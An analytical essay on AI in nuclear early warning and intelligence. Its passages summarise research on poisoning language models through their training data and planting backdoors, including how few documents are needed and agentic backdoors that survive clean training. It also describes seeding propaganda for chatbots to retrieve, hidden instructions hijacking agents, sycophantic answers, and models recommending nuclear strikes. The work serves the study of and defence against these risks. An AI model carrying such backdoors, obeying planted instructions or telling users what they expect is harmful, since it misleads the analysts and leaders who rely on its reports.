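Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting what they see. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), took it as given that AI is already in components of NC3. Those components could include maintenance software as well as missile tracking, so this is weak evidence that AI is used to assess warnings today.

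Several tools are in development. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would merge radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and deliver new data to users within five seconds. It would serve human operators and feed automated command systems directly. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the system is not yet in service.

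The Space Force also plans to demonstrate space-based missile interceptors by 2028, and its Space Systems Command says the interceptors and the tracking satellites must be integrated with AI. That integration concerns shooting missiles down, not deciding whether to launch.

Other uses are only proposals. Agahi mentions software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, and software that would detect a failing sensor. The second might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980. The first could confirm only missiles of a type whose launch has already been recorded, so a new type might look like a false alarm.

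### Public text that models learn from

*Data poisoning* means placing false or crafted material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, so an adversary can poison a model by publishing material online and waiting months for the next model, without any access to the company that trains it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an attacker would have to publish to corrupt a model. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The planted documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular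 trigger. A model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

In this experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, but 100 were too few. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents still poisoned it, though they made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

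The result is strong evidence of how little poisoned data an attack needs, but limited evidence of the harm it could do. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but which an analyst would notice at once. A deceiver would much rather have a model that plays down one country's troop movements. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A similar backdoor faded, slowly and unevenly, when they continued training on clean text.

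Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They planted text only in the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared, and larger models did so more often, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. Tests of the agents' ordinary abilities did not reveal the backdoor. The main experiments used far more planted text than 250 documents, though the largest model still misbehaved at times with about that amount.

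An attacker would also have to get the text past the filters that companies use to clean their training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen to comments planted on ordinary web pages. A comment planted on a given page had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. The paper estimates that getting 250 documents through would take between 100,000 and a million attempts, which automated commenting could manage.

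They then trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The raw models picked up the preference, but later training on clean conversations removed much of it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

So size made the backdoor stronger in one study and the bias weaker in the other. This is probably because clean training data includes many ordinary questions answered fairly, which reduces the bias, but doesn't include the rare trigger, so the response to it is never corrected. The backdoor is more worrying for warning systems because it could go undetected through years of peacetime testing and activate only in a crisis.

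An analyst using a poisoned model would see answers of the usual fluency and quality. The analyst's best chance of noticing the problem is to put the same question to models trained on different text, although models trained on the same web pages may share the fault. Asking in more than one language can also help. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Across countries, models described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom. The cross-country comparison is only a correlation, but the researchers trace the influence to training data. A government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons may be influencing foreign models unintentionally, and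 it now has a reason to do so deliberately.

### Documents that models retrieve

Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and base their answers on what they find. Planted material can then change their answers within hours, even without a new model.

The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and The Decoder, a technology news site, found that one of the pages drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that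 the articles were probably meant for chatbots. People call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the network. They repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. NewsGuard's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), referred to data that chatbots retrieve, although news coverage often described the problem as poisoned training data. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can quickly block a website from its search results but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned. Some developers remove the network's sites from the training text beforehand, as those who built the open European model described in *TildeOpen LLM*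 (2026) did.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted that grooming had worked. On one day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Manchester and Bern, repeating each several times, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

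Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations of the Pravda network's sites came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones that the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. Questions about the widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers reasoned that if the network had broadly infiltrated the chatbots, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of questions.

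Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and thirteen questions asked in English on a single day are too few to settle the matter. A small later check points the same way. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a writer's attempt to repeat two of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers. But gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations, and Lawfare, a national security publication, attributes some chatbot errors to each. Someone who wanted to fool a chatbot would have a better chance with a subject that nobody else had written about, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create such gaps on purpose.

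The data-void explanation is reassuring for ordinary users, who rarely ask about obscure claims, but much less so for intelligence analysts. An analyst may ask about something very specific that no reputable newspaper has covered, such as whether the brigade near a particular town left its garrison last night. Crises add to the problem because the first hours of any event are a data void, and satellite companies created another by withholding their images during the Iran war. An adversary would need only a plausible story and a few web pages that a search will find to fill such a void.

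The analyst would then see a well-written answer citing several pages, which may all be copies of one article. The surest way to check is to open the links and trace the pages to their origin. A warning in the answer may not be enough. Among the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing the false claim, about a third presented the sites' claims as one side of "conflicting reports". In a morning briefing on a tense border, conflicting reports of a mobilisation sound like a reason for concern.

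### Sensor feeds and stored records

To corrupt a sensor feed, an adversary would have to do more than publish material. It would have to get into a satellite link, a ground station or the software that combines the streams, or else recruit an insider or compromise a supplier. Operators would then see a track that looks real, as they did in 1979, or an empty screen when missiles were on the way. A missing track is harder to catch than a false one because operators have nothing on the screen to question. Software that discards false tracks would therefore be an attractive target, since an adversary could make it discard real ones.

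A comparison with sensors that the fault had not reached exposed the error in 1979. A system that merges all of its sources could weaken this check. If an intruder got into the engine that DIU has asked for, the radar track, satellite picture and intelligence report might all be wrong in the same way, and the operator would mistake their agreement for confirmation. DIU requires the software to show its reasoning, attach confidence scores and record where data came from. Those records would help an operator notice that two reports shared one source, unless the intruder had altered the records too.

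Stored data gets less attention than live feeds, but a warning system needs it as a baseline for what is normal. Suppose the adversary changed a year of archived pictures so that the brigade's sheds often appeared empty. The software would then treat tonight's empty sheds as routine and raise no alert. To make the change, the adversary would need stolen credentials or an insider with permission to edit the archive. An agency could detect it by comparing the archive with an offline copy, or by checking it against digital fingerprints taken when the pictures arrived.

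Correcting a false record in an archive might not undo the damage. Balakrishnan and colleagues want agencies to retrain their models continually, with people checking the work overnight, so a false record could get into a model by morning and stay there after someone had corrected the original. They list detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data as a critical technical challenge, and point out that combining more datasets makes each one harder to trace. Small collections also deserve attention, because when Souly and colleagues gave existing models extra training on a narrower task, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Most of that work used between about a thousand and a hundred thousand clean examples, which is closer to the size of an agency's own files than the whole web is.

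### Agents with permission to act

The software agents that now connect these sources create two dangers. A hostile agent can break in from outside, faster and more persistently than a human intruder. An agency's own agent can also go wrong, either because it has a backdoor or because it follows instructions hidden in a document it reads.

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that the government was working hard to protect its datasets from attacks by AI agents. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he and an intelligence official worried that agents would find new ways to access and alter intelligence. Bradley described such attacks as coming, but he did not say that one had changed an American intelligence file, and there is no public record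 of that happening.

The intelligence official also said that about ten years ago only specialists worked with certain kinds of imagery, whereas now dozens or even thousands of sources feed a picture that updates every 15 minutes and goes straight to operators. The official presented this as progress, but it could also make tampering harder to notice. An operator who sees an airfield as a coloured dot on a map has no chance to spot a doctored photograph that might look wrong to a specialist who has studied the airfield for years.

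The harm an agency's own AI agent could do depends mainly on its permissions. If it can only read, a hidden instruction might make it leave a report out of a summary. If it can also write, it might reclassify the report, merge it with another or delete it, and the analyst would see only that the task was complete. A log that the agent can't edit would record what it had done, but someone would still have to read it, and in a crisis there may be no one free to do so.

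### Why isolated systems are harder to reach

Nuclear systems are much better protected against most of this. Their data comes mainly from the state's own satellites and radars, which no one can influence by posting on the web. Many of the relevant AI tools would probably run on *air-gapped* computers, which have no connection to outside networks. An intruder who did get something in would find it very hard to tell whether it had worked.

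An air gap doesn't keep everything out, because someone has to carry software and updates across it. If an agency installed a model trained on public text, any backdoor in the model would come in with it. Hu and colleagues found that the trigger can be ordinary text already on the victim's computer, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything to activate the backdoor. In their experiment, though, the hidden command fetched further instructions from the internet, which an isolated machine could not do. A backdoor on such a machine would have to contain everything it needed in advance, and nobody has publicly shown one in a missile-warning system.

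Intelligence analysis uses public sources, which exposes it to corruption in a way that early warning isn't. Corrupting it could also affect the isolated early-warning system indirectly. Officers give the same alarm far more weight in a crisis than on an ordinary day, so someone who corrupted intelligence about the political situation could change how they interpret a genuine sensor fault without tampering with the sensor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that debates over human control of nuclear weapons tend to overlook the AI-generated assessments on which the humans rely. It recommends that periodic safety reviews of nuclear systems cover those assessments too.

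### Doubt without an intrusion

Suppose a model flags 80% of the weeks before an attack and 4% of quiet weeks. In a crisis where the chance of attack is 1 in 100, a week without a flag lowers that chance to about 1 in 475. Then a rumour spreads that the rival has poisoned the model. Analysts think there is a 50% chance that the rumour is true, in which case the model would flag weeks before an attack no more often than quiet ones. A week without a flag now lowers the chance of attack only to about 1 in 165, and a week with a flag raises it to 10% instead of 17%. Even if the rumour is completely false, it has made the model a worse source of warning and a much worse source of reassurance, and a government that can't be reassured by a week without a flag is more likely to raise its alert level as a precaution.

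An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect." Bradley worried that leaders who can't agree on what is true will struggle to act together against an attack.

A rival could gain something by merely claiming to have corrupted a system. An agency would find the claim hard to disprove, since a model with a backdoor can pass the same tests as a clean one. The agency might take a sound model out of service during a crisis and go back to sorting images by hand. Alyukov and colleagues mention that the people running Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to confuse researchers and partly to justify their budgets.

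## False warnings produced by a state's own AI tools

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An American analyst, not an adversary, had produced the false report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The warning concerned a cargo rather than an attack, but it passed through the same stages as any other, from collection to a decision to send armed forces.

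### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command, who had intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest (its cargo list), asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officials looked closely at the intelligence behind the report only after aircraft had taken off and armed personnel had prepared to board. They then found the chatbot's error and halted the operation.

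Each of these steps except the last weakened a safeguard. The right-hand column below is partly inference from how intelligence reporting normally works, because the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

| Step | Safeguard it weakened |
|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot what the manifest meant | A specialist's own reading of the cargo list |
| The chatbot merged public and classified material | Readers' ability to see which source supported the claim |
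| AI wrote the finding up as a standard report | Visible clues that the finding was tentative and machine-made |
| The report circulated through the military | Direct contact between the analyst and the people acting on the report |
| Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | Time to check, and the option of dropping the matter unnoticed |
| Officials examined the underlying intelligence | None: this check stopped the operation |

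The write-up probably did the most damage. An officer who receives a report in the usual format assumes that someone has weighed the sources and chosen the wording carefully, because until recently producing such a report required that work. In Jervis's terms, the format was an index of the work. AI can now produce the same format without it, and the officer cannot tell from the page whether anyone has done the work.

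Merging the sources mattered for a similar reason. A reader told that a finding rests on both public material and intercepts will tend to think that each confirms the other. In this case, a chatbot connected them through a single inference, and possibly neither source mentioned nuclear weapons.

Such a tool can also mislead because people use it so often. Very few cargoes contain weapons components, so even a low error rate can produce more false findings than true ones, as with the warning sensor on an ordinary day. The officer who receives a finding never sees the thousands of cargoes that the chatbot cleared. A finding is more likely to be true if the analyst already had grounds to suspect the ship, but CNN's sources do not appear to have said why this analyst was looking at this one.

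### What the sources establish

Everything known about the incident comes from anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passages of CNN's story that give the source counts. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from the same person.

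CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The type of chatbot matters for assigning blame, because putting classified intercepts into a commercial chatbot would ordinarily be a serious security breach by one analyst, whereas an error by a government system built for such material would suggest a failure in how the military tests and approves its tools. Accounts also differ on who made the mistake. The summary of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the passages from CNN attribute it to the chatbot.

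A few days after the story appeared, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The senators asked for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, to have unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the letter also raised a strike on Minab in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The letter adds political weight but no new evidence. It cites public reports of both events and, in the case of the ship, refers only to "potential" AI hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently.

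The senators complained more broadly that agencies had put speed first. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, but CNN reported that different organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. An officer who received the report about the ship therefore had no reason to assume either way whether anyone had checked it.

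### How close it came to a war

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary for The Intercept, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that it got little attention because the public was preoccupied with AI systems that act on their own. Biddle is right that no AI system acted on its own here. People asked the question and circulated the report, and officers gave the orders. Requiring human approval for every use of force would therefore have changed nothing, because humans did approve it.

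The claim about extinction also requires that American forces board the ship, that China respond with force, and that neither government back down. A precedent suggests they might have backed down. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, and when inspectors finally searched it in a Saudi port they found no such chemicals. China angrily demanded an apology and did not get one, but nobody fired a shot. However, the *Yinhe* affair took place in peacetime and ended with an agreed inspection. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been much more dangerous, though still a long way from a nuclear exchange.

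The *Yinhe* affair also shows that analysts made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. AI lets one person produce a convincing false report faster, and fewer colleagues need to see it along the way.

### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

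In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three allied and American airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system that tracked aircraft and told friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses this as its example of aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while frightened men in the control room reported that it was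 descending towards them.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. After a chatbot gets a hundred manifests right, an analyst learns to see checking its answers as a waste of time. The analyst is usually correct, but if the next answer is wrong, it will look just like the others.

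### Nine thousand adults and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military setting. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to judge whether pictures of military aircraft showed their own country's or an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and had five practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

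After giving an answer, most participants received advice. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The advice was randomly right in some rounds and wrong in others. Participants could then keep their answer or change it, and the main outcome measured was how often they changed it.

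People's willingness to change their answer on an algorithm's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that novices distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their understanding of it, and people who know a lot have seen it fail.

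The differences are fairly small, and they measure reliance rather than error. Someone who corrects a wrong answer on good advice counts as having switched, just like someone misled by bad advice. Reliance was also reasonable for many of these people. During practice, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, or 53%, when guessing would have scored 50%. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by listening to an adviser, but a trained analyst could.

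### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 future officers, all cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer, and counted how often people switched to a wrong answer that an algorithm had recommended.

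The cadets did so in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, against 9.0% for the civilians. These figures include rounds with correct advice, which could not have misled anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The real gap may be even larger, because there were only two possible answers and wrong advice therefore contradicted only people who began with the right one. The cadets probably began with the right answer more often, since they scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%.

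Cadets also rightly gave more weight to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested as for those described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them. Among the civilians, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect.

Cadets and civilians seemed about equally averse to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that training reduced over-reliance without making cadets more willing to accept good advice. These percentages are hard to take at face value because the number of rounds behind them is about what the design would produce if the researchers had included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Keeping an answer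 that the AI has just confirmed isn't a sign of distrust. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own judgement.

Training also may not explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets were American volunteers tested in 2025, after two years of widespread chatbot use, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians before they were trained. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove what caused the difference. They did not test serving officers or errors of omission.

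The biggest difference between these experiments and the case of the Chinese ship is the order of events. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. As far as anyone knows, the analyst asked the chatbot first. Someone who starts with the machine's answer has no earlier judgement for it to contradict, so error rates may be higher in an office where chatbots do the first reading than they were in the experiments.

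### AI advice on launching nuclear weapons

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a much smaller experiment in which 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

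Some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised language model. One group received sensible assessments in all of the first four crises. Another group saw the AI make one mistake, rating a plainly low-risk situation as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

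Among people who had seen only reliable AI advice, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI advice and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail. The summary doesn't give the number of people in each group, but 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44 would fit all the figures. If those counts are right, the effect comes from about eight people. The difference is large but the sample is small, so the experiment is worth repeating with several hundred participants.

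Tao found that participants tended to choose a strike once they thought the chance of an enemy launch was above about 61%. If a response is justified when the probability exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), a 61% threshold implies that a mistaken nuclear attack is only about one and a half times as bad as failing to strike before a real one. A president might well set the threshold far higher, and the AI's estimate of 67% would then fall well short of it. The estimate was persuasive here partly because it was just above the participants' own threshold.

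Tao acknowledges the study's limits. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody is under real pressure in a survey. The study also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to an apparent authority rather than to a machine. In a real crisis, leaders might be more careful because the stakes are real, or less careful because they are exhausted, face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and have watched the system perform well for years instead of four times.

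One visible failure removed the bias, which may be the experiment's most useful result because it suggests that operators should see their systems fail during training. But the experiment did not include a crisis in which the AI was right and the calm indicators were wrong, so people who have seen a failure might also ignore a true alarm. An air-defence crew that doubts its system too much could repeat the mistake of the *Vincennes*.

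Tao also gave the test to two language models, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice that had always been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited only the indicators, not the AI's assessment. Both models are now very old, so their launch rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The experiment still illustrates a risk in using one AI tool to check another. If the checker has already read the first tool's conclusion, it may repeat that conclusion and give reasons that appear independent. Tao therefore recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data.

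### Leaders who stopped to ask questions

Experienced people sometimes take longer to decide when AI advises them. In a simulated Taiwan crisis hosted in 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, participants playing national leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

Whether such delay is dangerous depends on the kind of warning, although some writers on nuclear strategy treat it as a danger in itself because a commander may need to act quickly. A leader who spends twenty minutes questioning an AI assessment of incoming missiles has used up most of the time available. In a crisis that lasts for days, a twenty-minute delay does little harm, and the check that halted the boarding of the Chinese ship was a delay of this kind. The Taiwan exercise shows that leaders can respond this way but not how often they would, because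 it was a single game with no real missiles, and the novelty of the AI drew much of the attention.

Taken with the experiments, it also suggests that deference to AI depends on the user's position. A junior analyst with a queue of manifests has every reason to accept the chatbot's answer and move on, while a national security adviser has staff who can look into it. But the adviser usually sees the answer only after the analyst has put it into an official report, where nothing shows that it came from AI.

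### Synthetic foresight

The AI tools discussed so far answer questions about the present, such as what a ship is carrying. Governments are also interested in using language models to imagine what a rival might do next. *Synthetic foresight* is a recent term for the results. The term relies on a distinction between forecasting, which uses past data to estimate how likely an event is, and foresight, which imagines many possible futures so that leaders will be less surprised by whichever one occurs. Leaders aren't supposed to believe any one of these futures, but a language model can write one with maps, a timetable and a percentage, and a leader in a hurry may read it as a forecast.

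"AI, Strategic Warning and the Manipulation of Adversary Perceptions" identifies three ways false warnings from a state's own AI tools could make a crisis more dangerous. One is that extreme scenarios come to seem normal. Human analysts have usually been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters, because such predictions nearly always turn out wrong and damage the analyst's reputation. A model has no reputation to lose and can produce a hundred accounts of a Chinese nuclear response to American naval patrols in a morning. Planners who read enough of them may start to base their plans on an event that was never probable.

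Another risk is that AI tools make ambiguous acts look hostile. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. American analysts understood this as restraint, but an AI system might have classified it as aggression. A current language model could explain the restrained reading if asked, so the danger comes more from a display that reduces the model's output to a label and a confidence score than from limits in the model's reasoning.

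In the last mechanism, two states each react to forecasts from their own AI systems. In an invented crisis set in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82% chance that China will strike Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American commanders raise the alert level and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. A Chinese system classifies these moves as preparation for an attack, which it rates as 91% likely, so China mobilises missile brigades. Starfire counts the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

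Bayes' rule shows Starfire's error. To move from 82% to 95%, it must treat the mobilisation as about four times as probable if China is planning an attack as if it isn't. But China has just watched American bombers disperse and would probably mobilise in either case. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate should stay close to 82%. A system that doesn't take its own side's actions into account will mistake a rival's fearful reaction for preparation to attack. People make the same error without software, as the KGB did when RYaN's questionnaires produced the alarming reports that its headquarters had asked for.

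The evidence for synthetic foresight as a whole is thin. Starfire is fictional, and so is a companion story set in 2029, in which an Indian system mistakes a Pakistani exercise for preparations to threaten nuclear use. Language models, including ChatGPT, helped write both, partly to show how such models portray a crisis. These stories can show that a chain of events is coherent, but the writer chose to have the cautious colonel lose the argument. In the real incident of spring 2026, someone asked to see the underlying intelligence and the cautious side won.

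The loop can occur even when nobody trusts a machine too much, because a rival may also misread a sensible precaution. RSIS proposes asking, before acting on an AI-assisted warning, whether others will see the response, whether it can be undone, and whether it creates commitments or closes off options. By that test, sending aircraft towards the Chinese ship was visible but reversible, while putting armed men on its deck would have been visible and irreversible.

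### Overload and the numbness of large numbers

Some weaknesses in this process lie with the people who make the final decisions, so better software would not fix them all. The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, who studies cyber and nuclear policy, have drawn attention to overload and psychological blind spots in nuclear decisions. Slovic is best known for work on *psychic numbing*, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk. In one experiment, he and his colleagues found that people thought saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

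Slovic has also studied how people choose between goals that are hard to compare. They tend to favour the option that does better on the goal that is easier to defend to others, even when they say they value the other goal as much. In a nuclear crisis, the goal that is easier to defend is likely to be the security of one's own country.

AI advice could aggravate both weaknesses. A recommendation to strike comes with a precise probability of attack, which a leader can repeat to colleagues and later to an inquiry, while the number of deaths the strike would cause is too large to grasp emotionally. Information overload adds to the effect, since a leader who can't read 25 indicators in under two minutes, let alone several thousand, will welcome a single figure. These claims extrapolate from experiments on ordinary people, most of which didn't involve AI.

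### AI as a check on human error

The same tools could also correct human errors. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study diplomacy, argue that the "detached and unemotional analysis" of AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see events as their opponent does and find options short of force. An adviser who has been awake for thirty hours may think of only two responses, to strike or to do nothing. With a language model, the adviser can get twenty in a few seconds, along with an explanation of how the opponent would see each one. Even if most of them are useless, one good option could make a difference.

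AI can help clarify facts as well as options. Analytic tools reportedly clarified what was happening at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. If a system on the *Vincennes* had interrupted the crew to tell them the aircraft was climbing, it might have saved 290 lives. These benefits are harder to document than failures because a false alarm that an AI tool correctly dismisses is unlikely to be reported. A count of public incidents therefore makes the technology look worse than it is.

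The way people question a model affects a good deal whether it widens a leader's thinking. Language models tend to agree with their users. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be part of a nuclear programme is likely to get a yes, because pumps, valves and strong alloys are used in many industries, including the nuclear industry. If the analyst instead asks for the five most likely explanations of the same manifest, an oil refinery or a chemical plant will probably appear near the top. CNN's sources described the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship, but the analyst's exact question is not public.

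## How language models signal and deceive in simulated crises

A language model that can explain how an opponent would see each option can also help a government shape what the opponent believes. Suppose a state sends a missile brigade out of its garrison and wants its rival to believe this is the yearly exercise, whether or not it is. The model could list what the rival's analysts already expect and which sources they trust. It could draft one announcement for the rival's foreign ministry, which hopes for reassurance, and another for its general staff, which counts vehicles. It could then read both drafts in the role of the rival and describe how it would interpret them. A government telling the truth could use the same method to make its reassurance easier to believe.

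Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, described tools under development to help senior American officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action. In their example, a staff officer gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. They listed interpreting an adversary's intentions and devising signals of resolve among the tasks that need human insight.

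No government is publicly known to have let a model send signals on its behalf. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Those statements don't cover whether a model may draft warnings.

### The wargames of 2024

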